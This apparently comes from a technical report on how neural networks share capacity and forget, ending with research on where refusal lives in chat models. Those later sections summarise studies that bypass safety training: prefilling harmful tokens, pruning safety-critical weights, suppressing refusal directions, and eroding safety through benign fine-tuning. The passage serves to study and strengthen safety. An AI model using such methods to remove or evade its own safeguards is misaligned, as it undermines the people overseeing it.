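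Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* that a model needs few extra dimensions for each language it adds. The minimum number of dimensions needed to represent the same concepts in L languages grows only in proportion to log L. The proof covers representations that meet three conditions: similarities between concepts have the same ranking in every language, each word is closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept, and no two points are too close to tell apart.

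The proof that so few are enough gives each concept c a vector z_c of length 1 and each language ℓ a vector u_ℓ of length r, in separate dimensions. The representation of a word is the two vectors side by side:

x = (z_c, u_ℓ)/√(1 + r²).

"Dog" and "Hund" share the same z and differ only in u. Within one language, u is the same for every word, so the similarity between concepts c and d is

(z_c·z_d + r²)/(1 + r²).

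This preserves the original ranking. Across languages, translations stay closest to each other as long as the language vectors point in fairly similar directions. The number of distinguishable vectors that meet this condition grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions, less than half a percent of the width of SK Telecom's A.X K2, are enough for 7,000 languages.

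The theorem and the scaling law can both hold because they measure different kinds of capacity. The theorem counts the dimensions needed to hold finished representations, while the scaling law counts parameters, which also have to produce those representations. A network must learn that "dog", "Hund" and "perro" mean the same thing, and each new language with an unrelated vocabulary adds more associations to store. The toy models showed the same gap between storing features and computing them. The theorem also assumes that all languages share one set of concepts, and it proves that a good arrangement exists without showing that training will find it.

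Bafna and colleagues trained small four-layer models on up to 100 languages under eight combinations of data, computing budget and evaluation. As they added languages, the models' representations got steadily worse in four of the combinations. In the other four, at least one measure stayed stable or improved, and these were generally the cases where the tested languages still had plenty of training text.

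Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, looked for signs of crowding in existing models. They used sentence pairs that share a word, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how closely the word's two meanings were related, and the study tested how well the distance between a model's two representations of the word predicted those ratings. Of the 24 English, Spanish and multilingual models tested, the multilingual ones predicted the ratings less well, even after accounting for model size.

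Trott and Rivière considered three possible reasons for the multilingual penalty. The multilingual models' representations were less spread out, their vocabularies split more words into pieces, and in Spanish they gave less attention to the word that determined the meaning. Together these measures accounted statistically for the whole penalty. However, more attention to that word was associated with worse performance, the opposite of what Trott and Rivière expected, and the study cannot show that any of the three caused the penalty. Word splitting also reflects a limited vocabulary, which a developer could enlarge without widening the network's layers.

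### When two tasks pull on the same weights

Interference happens through the updates that training makes to shared weights. For each task, the gradient is a list of numbers showing how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. For two tasks with gradients g₁ and g₂, the cosine

cos θ = (g₁·g₂)/(‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

measures how far the gradients agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Gradient conflict means that the cosine is negative, in which case a small step that improves one task makes the other worse. Wang and colleagues compared gradients between languages every ten steps during pre-training and found such conflicts.

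If a network has two weights and the loss gradient is (2, 1) for maths and (−1, 1) for refusal, the cosine between the two gradients is −1/√10, or about −0.32. A gradient descent step on maths alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). To a first approximation, the maths loss falls by 0.5 and the refusal loss rises by 0.1.

If the model trains on both tasks equally, the combined gradient is (1, 2), and the same step size lowers the maths loss by 0.4 and the refusal loss by 0.1. Both tasks improve despite the conflict, but more slowly than they would alone. If maths has three times the weight of refusal, the combined gradient is (5, 4), and the maths loss falls by 1.4 while the refusal loss rises by 0.1. With these gradients, refusal gets worse whenever maths has more than twice its weight in the mixture. Refusal could therefore get worse even in joint training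 if safety data is a small share of the mixture.

Two tasks can conflict during training even when the network is large enough for both. Checking their gradients after training has settled is a better test of capacity. The weighted gradients then add up to zero, either because both are zero and no small change would help either task, or because they are nonzero and exactly opposed, so any small step that helps one task hurts the other. A shortage of capacity would produce opposed gradients, but so could training that settled on a poor solution.

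### The alignment tax

Safety training can also harm capabilities, an effect known as the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of safer and less safe answers, and its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 75.4% to 62.6%. The same training lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 81.7% to 80.7%.

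One explanation is that safety and helpfulness need the same parts of the network. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, using three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They ranked every neuron by how much its activity changed after safety training. Then they used activation patching, which means copying activations from one model into another while it runs. At each token of the less safe model's answer, they replaced the activity of the top-ranked neurons with that of the same neurons in the safety-trained model.

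Patching about 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, recovered more than 90% of the safety improvement. Patching the same number of random neurons had no effect. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with models trained to be helpful and found many of the same neurons. Neurons important for reasoning overlapped much less with the safety neurons.

They then took the roughly 15,000 neurons common to safety and helpfulness and copied their activations between a safety-trained and a helpfulness-trained version of each model. The table shows how the automatic scores for harm and for helpfulness changed.

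| Model | Helpful activations in the safe model: harm | Helpfulness | Safe activations in the helpful model: harm | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +9.7 | +9.3 | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | +7.4 | +7.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | +2.8 | +2.1 | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In every model, activations that made answers more helpful also made them more harmful, and those that made answers safer also made them less helpful. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness require different activity from the same neurons.

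The patching is good evidence that these neurons affect both behaviours, but it doesn't show that the models lacked the capacity for both. The training method could only turn existing neurons up or down, which made reusing the same neurons more likely. The researchers also scored helpfulness on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A fully helpful answer to a request for bomb instructions is unsafe, so the two goals conflict however large the network is. A capacity shortage would be a more convincing explanation if safety training damaged answers to harmless requests and no other training method could avoid the damage.

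Niu and colleagues tried to avoid that damage by keeping safety updates away from the inputs that general tasks use. Consider one layer, which turns an input k into Wk. They ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code through the model and collected the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K. If a safety update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK,

and the layer's output on those inputs stays the same.

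To find such updates, they computed the eigenvectors of KKᵀ and kept only those with eigenvalues close to zero, which are directions that general tasks hardly use. They made these the columns of a matrix Û and multiplied each safety gradient by ÛÛᵀ, which removes the part that would affect general tasks. For example, if a layer has two inputs and general tasks use only the first, a gradient row of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The update can still change the response to a harmful request, but only through the second input. The method is called null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained.

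The next table compares NSPO with three other methods from the same experiments. Safe RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning that balances helpfulness against harm, and BFPO is a preference method that trains on a mix of safety and general data. The ASR figures come from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Training | Llama: ASR | Llama: maths | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
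| None added | 7.5% | 75.4% | 13.8% | 81.7% |
| Safety preferences | 5.7% | 62.6% | 18.3% | 80.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 41.3% | 51.7% | 32.3% | 75.3% |
| BFPO | 4.2% | 78.3% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
| NSPO | 0.2% | 76.4% | 0.5% | 82.0% |

BFPO and NSPO improved both safety and maths scores in both models. If these models had been too small for both, every method that improved safety should have lowered maths accuracy. Safe RLHF made both scores worse. At this size, most of the loss in maths accuracy therefore seems to come from how the developer trains the model.

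A comparison in NSPO supports this. Without the projection, the same reinforcement learning made the models safe but badly damaged their general capabilities. A standard penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs protected those capabilities but lost much of the safety. NSPO largely kept both, although Llama's score for following instructions fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. None of the seven capability tests measured over-refusal, so an increase in it may have gone undetected.

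When Niu and colleagues used more general examples to build K in NSPO, capabilities held up better but safety improved less, because fewer directions were left for safety updates. Safety and general capabilities were competing for room in a fairly literal sense. But this limit applies only to updates that leave general behaviour unchanged. If training could rearrange both behaviours, the network might still have room for them.

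### Refusal across languages

A model might refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in Swahili because the languages compete for capacity, or because it lacked safety examples in Swahili. Missing examples can have a large effect. In Wang and colleagues' name-finding experiments, bilingual models averaged 84.7 when fine-tuned on examples in the tested language and 57.4 when fine-tuned only on English examples. Capacity can't explain this gap, because the pre-trained models were the same in both cases.

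The geometry from Bafna and colleagues suggests how refusal might fail in the same way. Suppose a model refuses whenever a·z_c + b·u_ℓ exceeds a threshold, where z_c represents the meaning of the request, u_ℓ represents its language, and a and b are learned weights. If every safety example is in English, b·u_ℓ is the same in all of them, and nothing in training teaches the model to ignore the language. In Swahili that term may be lower, which would make the model refuse too rarely, or higher, which would make it refuse too often. This conjecture does not require a shortage of capacity, but the embedding experiments did not test it.

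Separating the languages inside the network could make the problem worse. The private feed-forward layers that nearly removed interference in name-finding also cut the score for English-only fine-tuning from 57.4 to 13.8. If the same holds for refusal, a design that protects each language from the others would also stop English safety training from carrying over to the other languages.

Adding languages to the safety data could weaken English refusals by leaving fewer English examples. If a developer has room for 10,000 safety examples and spreads them evenly over ten languages, English gets only 1,000. To test for competition, the developer would keep all 10,000 English examples, add the other languages on top, and train on the English examples for the same number of passes. If English refusals still weakened, and weakened less in larger models, competition would be the more likely cause.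 The pre-training results of Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English refusals would mostly stay as strong, though they did not study safety training or any other post-training.

Such a test also needs to measure how well the model understands each language. A model that barely understands Swahili may fail to recognise a harmful request, but its answer may be too confused to help anyone. Its refusal rate and harm rate would then both be low, and better Swahili could raise both.

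## How learning a new task overwrites an old one

Overwriting happens when new training changes weights that an old behaviour also uses. The damage depends on how far those weights move and how sensitive the old behaviour is to the change.

### What happens during the new training

Suppose a network has learned task A and now trains only on task B. Each step follows the gradient of the task B loss, so nothing corrects the side effects on task A. Over many steps, these can add up to catastrophic forgetting.

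An example made up for this report shows the effect in a network with two weights, a and b. After training on task A, both weights are zero. The loss on A is 50a², which is zero only when a is zero and does not depend on b. The loss on B is ½(a + b − 1)², which is zero whenever the two weights add up to 1. Training on B raises both weights equally until a = b = ½. The loss on B is then zero, but the loss on A has risen from 0 to 12.5.

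The setting a = 0, b = 1 would have given zero loss on both tasks, so the network had enough capacity for both. Training on the two tasks together would have found that setting, but training on task B alone can stop at a = b = ½, where the task B loss is also zero.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar argument about real networks. Mixing the data from all tasks avoids forgetting, because training can then adjust the weights for every task at once. A network with more weights than it needs also probably has a good solution for the new task close to its solution for the old one. In the paper's main test, a network learned to read handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. Under ordinary training, performance on the first task dropped sharply once training on the second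 began, and kept getting worse.

### How much the old loss rises

Let Δθ be the list of changes that the new training makes to the weights. If the changes are small, the old task's loss rises by about

ΔL ≈ gᵀΔθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ,

where g is the gradient of the old loss before the new training starts. H, the Hessian, is the table of the old loss's second derivatives, which describe its curvature, or how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. If training on the old task ended at a minimum, g is zero and only the curvature term remains:

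ΔL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ λ_max ‖Δθ‖².

λ_max is the largest curvature in any direction, and ‖Δθ‖ is the total size of the update. The rise reaches this limit only if the whole update points in the direction of largest curvature.

For example, a step of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss on the old task by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The same step in a direction with curvature 1 raises it by only 0.005. Doubling the step quadruples the increase in both cases.

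The gradient conflict described for joint training concerns the first term, gᵀΔθ. This term is zero at a minimum of the old loss, because the old gradient is zero there, but performance on the old task can still drop badly. The refusal loss may not be at such a minimum, since developers train refusal alongside other goals. In that case, the first term could make refusal either better or worse.

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derived the bound and tested it on pairs of shuffled-digit tasks. They compared ordinary training with settings meant to produce flatter minima, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The forgetting score was 1.6 with these settings on both tasks, 4.8 with them on the first task only, 12.5 with them on the second only, and 19.4 with them on neither. How the network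 learned the old task therefore mattered more than how it learned the new one. The settings also affect how far the weights move, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of curvature.

Later work applies the same reasoning to language models. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) uses the largest-curvature bound to design a fine-tuning method. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024), which included safety tasks in its tests, reports less forgetting after tasks that ended in flatter minima.

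### Fisher information and elastic weight consolidation

The full Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to compute. A common substitute is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a weight affects the probabilities the model gives to its outputs. For weight θ_i it is

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ)/∂θ_i)²,

where x is an input from the old task and y is an output drawn from the model's own probabilities. Near a minimum that fits the data well, F_i approximates the second derivative of the loss with respect to θ_i. It needs only first derivatives, which training computes anyway.

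In the simplest case, a single weight θ sets the probability p of answering "yes", with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A small change to θ has much less effect on a confident answer.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the Fisher information in elastic weight consolidation (EWC). While the network learns task B, EWC adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to task A:

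L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_{A,i})².

θ*_{A,i} is the value of weight i after training on A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty works like a set of springs that pull the weights back to their old values, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

In the two-weight example, the old loss has curvature 100 for a and zero for b, so EWC holds a in place and leaves b free. Training on B now ends at a = 0, b = 1, with no loss on either task. If the penalty were instead ½(a² + b²), which constrains both weights equally, training would stop at a = b = ⅓. The loss on A would be 5.6, and the loss on B would still be slightly above zero.

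Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern with the shuffled digits. Equal springs reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly, whereas EWC let it learn the new task and keep the old one. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, capping each game's score at 1, the human level, for a maximum total of 10. The total stayed below 1 with ordinary training. The network learned several games with EWC, though it did not match ten separate networks.

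They attribute part of this shortfall to how they estimated each weight's importance. When they changed weights in ways that should have had no effect according to the Fisher information, the network still played worse. EWC also scores each weight separately, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, confirmed on shuffled and rotated digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

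### Why new updates hit sensitive directions

The quadratic formula alone does not explain why forgetting is so severe. In a trained network, the loss on the old task is nearly flat in most directions and sharp in only a few, so a random update would mostly move the weights in flat directions and do little damage. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore expected the bound based on the largest curvature to be loose in large networks.

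Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, trained image networks on one task and then measured how the updates for a new task lined up with the curvature of the old task's loss. Nearly 10% of the update (by squared length) fell on the 0.06% of directions in which that loss curved most sharply, more than 150 times the share expected by chance. This alignment made forgetting roughly a thousand times worse than random updates of the same size would have. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences.

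Peng and colleagues compare this overwriting to an adversarial attack on the old knowledge, although nothing in the new training targets the old task. They explain that training computes a layer's update by combining the signal from earlier layers with the error passed back from later ones. After training on the old task, those other layers transmit a few directions strongly and nearly block the rest, so the new update is concentrated in these few directions. The old task is sensitive to these directions too, because changes in others hardly reach the output. The effect is minimal in a single-layer network, which has no other layers to filter the update, but it appears as soon as the network has two layers.

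The proof covers only the first step of training on the new task, applies only to networks without nonlinear functions such as the ReLU, and assumes that the new data are a random rotation of the old. The measurements come from ordinary nonlinear networks, but these were small and not pre-trained. How strongly the effect applies to a chat model is therefore uncertain.

Gradient projection methods, which include the null-space method for reducing the alignment tax, remove the part of an update that would change a layer's response to old inputs. To reduce forgetting further, Peng and colleagues added a similar filter for the error signal passed back through the network. On a sequence of ten image tasks, the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 8.4 points to 1.4, and final accuracy rose from 82.0% to 86.6%. Accuracy on each task just after learning it fell slightly, from 89.6%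 to 87.9%. The network was the same size in both cases, so most of the original forgetting did not come from a lack of capacity.

### Lost features and misread features

A rise in the loss on the old task doesn't show whether the network has lost the knowledge behind the old behaviour or just stopped using it correctly. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by tracking individual features, each stored as a direction in a layer and read by later parts of the network.

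A feature fades when its direction gets shorter, which weakens its signal relative to the features it overlaps with. It can also rotate towards other features, which increases the overlap. Both changes lower its share of the layer's capacity, the C_i of the toy models, and later layers cannot fully reverse them. In readout misalignment, the layer still represents the feature, but later layers read along the wrong direction. For example, if a feature moves from the direction (1, 0) to (0, 1), a later layer that still reads along (1, 0) gets zero. A new readout along (0, 1) would recover the feature completely.

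To see which features move, Masip and colleagues analysed a small linear model. It stores each feature i along a direction φ_i, and a readout w combines them into a prediction,

ŷ = w·(f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + …),

where f_i is how strongly the feature is present. After one training example with correct answer y, gradient descent with learning rate η changes the direction by

Δφ_i = −η(ŷ − y) f_i w.

Training on a new task leaves a feature's direction unchanged if the feature is absent from the new data, because f_i = 0. If the feature is present but irrelevant to the new task, its direction still moves, and training on that task does nothing to preserve it.

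Refusal is less safe in real networks than this implies, even during training on maths problems, where the harm feature is absent. Some training methods shrink all weights slightly at every step, so unused features gradually fade. In a deep network, a feature's direction also depends on earlier layers that other features share. When Masip and colleagues added more layers to the model, it forgot old tasks even when the new ones shared no features with them.

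They tested the theory on a model that stored 80 features in 20 dimensions and learned five tasks in sequence. After each task, they measured how much of its original accuracy on earlier tasks the model had lost. They then trained a new linear readout, called a probe, on the same features to see how much of the lost accuracy it would recover.

| Features shared between tasks | Role of shared features in the new task | Accuracy lost | Accuracy lost with a new probe |
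|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Unrelated to the old role | 26% | 12% |
| All | Same as before | 21% | Almost none |
| All | Opposite | 33% | 16% |

In the first row, more than half of the apparent forgetting was misreading. In the second row, nearly all of it was, because the features had grown longer with further training and the old readout was still set for their earlier length. The loss in the last row is less obvious because the features grew stronger and their capacity rose. But they had also moved relative to one another, so even a new probe could not separate them as well as before.

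Results from a trained vision model were different. Masip and colleagues trained a small transformer on five pairs of image classes, one pair at a time, and estimated its features with a crosscoder, a tool that finds features common to several versions of a model. They rebuilt the old readouts from the features' new directions, which should have restored accuracy if misreading were the main problem. Accuracy recovered for the first task but barely for the others, so fading was probably the main cause of forgetting. In a variant where all ten classes shared one output layer, overlap seemed to matter more. This was one small case study, and a crosscoder only approximates a model's features.

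*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that drops in a language model's performance often reflect a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply knowledge to a given task, more than a loss of knowledge. If refusal fails in this way, a little retraining might restore it, whereas a refusal feature that has faded away would take longer to rebuild.

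### Which features are most vulnerable

In a crowded layer, overwriting damages some features more than others. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, tracked features in a network that had to pass them through a narrow layer. One version had 50 features and nine dimensions. A fixed random network turned combinations of features into input signals, so the researchers knew which features each input contained. The trained network learned tasks in sequence, each with its own set of features, and replayed some old examples as it learned new tasks.

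They measured each feature's strength R, the length of its direction, and its overlap S, the sum of the squared projections of other features onto that direction. They then fitted an equation for how fast R changes. Features that were both weak and highly overlapped lost strength fastest. Strong features largely kept their strength despite heavy overlap, and features became more stable the longer ago the network had learned them.

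These two measures are closely related to the capacity C_i. Putting R and S into its definition gives

C_i = R²/(R² + S).

With an overlap of 1, a feature of strength 3 has a capacity of 0.9, while one of strength 0.3 has about 0.08. The features with the smallest share of the layer are therefore the most vulnerable. This link follows from the definitions, but Wasilewski and colleagues did not report it.

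The experiment has several limits. Every feature was equally rare, no two tasks shared features, and the fitted equation varied between runs, although its main pattern did not. The researchers measured the strength of features, not whether the network still gave correct answers. The narrow layer always had fewer dimensions than there were features, so the study shows which features weaken when dimensions are scarce, but not whether they would have persisted in a wider layer.

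### What would show a shortage of capacity

A network can forget an old task without any shortage of capacity. The two-weight example shows this exactly, and the results from EWC and gradient projection suggest it is also true of larger networks. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) also argues that the number of parameters does not determine forgetting. It contrasts a system of 2.7 million parameters with a hypernetwork (a network that generates the weights of another) that can avoid forgetting with fewer than 100,000. However, the hypernetwork receives a signal that identifies the current task, which an ordinary chat model does not get.

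Showing that larger networks forget less would not be enough to prove that tasks compete for capacity. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) found that the weights of wider networks move a shorter distance during new training. By the quadratic formula, the shorter distance alone reduces forgetting, even if the narrower network had plenty of room for both tasks.

The comparison of joint and sequential training described earlier is a better test, but the gap between the two reflects more than forgetting. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, saved a copy of an image network after each stage of sequential training and combined the features from all the copies, so that nothing learned earlier could be lost. A network trained jointly on the accumulated data still produced better features. Training on all the data together evidently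 helps a network learn patterns that it misses when trained on each part separately.

If the network had too little capacity for both tasks, even joint training would fail. In the two-weight example, suppose that task B needed a = 1 instead of a + b = 1. Task A would still need a = 0, so no setting could satisfy both. In a real network, the sign of a shortage is that a jointly trained network does worse than separate networks of the same size, one for each task, and that this gap disappears at larger sizes. Researchers would also need to check that longer or better training does not close the gap. A gap that persisted at every size could mean that the two tasks demand incompatible answers.

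## Where safety behaviours sit inside a trained model

New training damages an old behaviour most when it changes the weights that behaviour is sensitive to. If refusal depended on a small, separate part of the network, a small change to that part could remove refusal and leave maths and grammar intact. Researchers have looked for this kind of concentration in the tokens of a model's answers, its weights and its activations. They found signs of it in all three, but later work has complicated each finding.

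### The first few tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. When they gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

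Beginning the answer with a refusal greatly reduces harmful answers even in a model without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the same opening lowered the figure from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining seldom go on to help, so safety training can work by teaching little more than the opening.

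The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is the probability of its first token h₁ times the probability of the rest:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. For example, if P(h₁ | x) falls from 0.5 to 0.001 and the second factor stays at 0.8, the probability of the harmful answer falls from 0.4 to 0.0008. But if the model produces h₁, it still completes the harmful answer 80% of the time.

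Qi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They measured the KL divergence between chat models and their base versions on a set of harmful answers. KL divergence is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. It was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. When an answer already began with harmful text, the attack success rate against the chat models rose from near zero to over 50%.

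They suggest that the training data cause this. People do not naturally write example answers that start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what would have followed.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue an answer in the way it began. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the training loss is −log p. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's raw score, the number that the model converts into a probability, is −(1 − p), so training pushes the score up with a strength of 0.99 when p = 0.01 but only 0.01 when p = 0.99. A base model usually gives "I cannot" a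 low probability after a harmful request, but once those words are there, it can predict much of the rest. It therefore learns much more from the opening than from the later tokens.

Lyu and colleagues prove this for supervised fine-tuning and for a common form of preference training. They assume that every later token already has a probability of at least 1 − ε. Under further conditions on the training steps, the later tokens' contribution to the gradient shrinks in proportion to √ε or faster, and their probabilities stay close to their values in the base model.

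Their measurements support a weaker version of this account. In two base Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, where the push on the weights is still half as strong as for a completely unexpected token. A refusal also has many more late tokens than early ones, so the smaller pushes could add up unless they pull the weights in different directions. The account explains why a model learns more from an early token than from a late one, but it doesn't show that the model learns almost nothing from the late tokens.

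Other training methods make refusals less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its general ability. When an answer already contained 40 harmful tokens, the attack success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, while general quality dropped slightly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, between positions 20 and 100 of an answer, staged preference training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training.

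The opening of a response also matters in benign fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a penalty that mainly kept the probabilities of the first five tokens near their original values, it rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well. Most of the safety loss here therefore came from changes to the opening. On maths problems, the penalty reduced performance more, lowering accuracy after training from 41.7% to 37.4%. A Gemma model lost little safety on either task even without the penalty.

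Training on a small part of the vocabulary may also be enough to strengthen refusal. *SafeSteer* (Li, An et al., 2026) limited safety training to the probabilities of 50 tokens and used only 100 harmful requests. Across seven tests, the average attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no loss in average capability, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both models had already had safety training, so the experiment doesn't show that 50 tokens would be enough to teach refusal from scratch. The main comparison also didn't measure over-refusal.

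### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in the Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusal but little for anything else. They found that about 3% of the weights fit this description. Removing them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, down from 58%.

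The 3% figure is small partly because the search excluded weights that were also important for general ability. When the researchers removed the weights most important for refusal without this exclusion, general accuracy fell to about 35%. Refusal evidently relies on shared weights as well as the 3%, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that safety and helpfulness share many neurons.

Information about harm is also widespread in the network. Wei and colleagues applied a simple classifier to the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For over half of the heads, the classifier could tell harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy.

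If refusal depended only on the safety-critical weights, freezing them should protect it. To test this, Wei and colleagues froze the weights that ranked highest for safety and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

| Share of weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | ASR after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 94% |
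| 67% | 23% | 89% |

Freezing the weights most important to safety helped after very little fine-tuning but hardly at all after 100 examples. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safety mechanism. Frozen weights can also stop working as intended when changes in earlier layers alter their input. Safety can therefore fail even if fine-tuning never changes those weights.

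### Refusing harm and producing it

Safety training could also change a model's ability to write harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights behind that ability. They scored each weight by how much it helped the model produce harmful answers, excluded the weights needed for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring remaining weights to zero. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

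Removing the weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had bypassed refusal. General ability stayed largely intact, although the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. Removing weights found through malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harm share part of the mechanism. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The researchers could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities when they tried to remove it in the same way.

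The separation was much clearer in chat models than in their base versions, where cutting harmful answers usually damaged general ability too. Orgad and colleagues call this change mechanistic compression, because harmful answers come to depend on a smaller and more separate set of weights. They tracked it through successive versions of Olmo 3 7B. After pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, most of the apparent separation disappeared when they disabled refusal, but from preference training onward it remained. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an assistant without explicit safety training, showed no separation once they disabled refusal.

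Safety training therefore seems to change more than refusal, although the comparison cannot fully separate its effects from those of longer training. Counting refusals would not detect this change. Chat models still write harmful answers when something bypasses refusal, so compression doesn't make them safe. It also doesn't delete the underlying knowledge, because fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability that the researchers had removed.

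The tiny share of weights is also weak evidence of how much capacity harmful answers need. Orgad and colleagues stress that these weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers. Writing malware, for example, also requires the weights for programming and English.

### One refusal direction or several

A model such as Llama-2-7B represents each token at each layer with 4,096 numbers, called activations. A refusal direction is a direction in the space of these activations that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found one such direction in each chat model they tested (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). Suppressing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless ones. They concluded that this single direction was necessary and sufficient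 for refusal.

A safety behaviour may depend on one direction among thousands and still involve much of the model. Each layer adds its output to the same running set of activations, so weights throughout the network can affect how strongly that direction appears.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that there is only one direction. They used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal, and found whole cones of them. A cone contains every combination

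r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N,

where the b's are perpendicular directions and the λ's are zero or positive, though not all zero. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the directions generally became less effective as the number of dimensions rose.

Even perpendicular directions were not always independent, because suppressing one in an early layer could weaken another in a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that left one another unchanged at every layer, and still found several. Their method finds directions that can change refusal, but the model may not normally use them. For one direction, they showed that changing the text of a request could also shift the model along it.

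In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions. The researchers suggest that wider layers leave more room for separate refusal directions. The 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120 dimensions, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. If they are right, extra capacity might make refusal more redundant. However, the models differ in more than width, and the researchers did not test whether those with larger cones keep their refusals better during fine-tuning.

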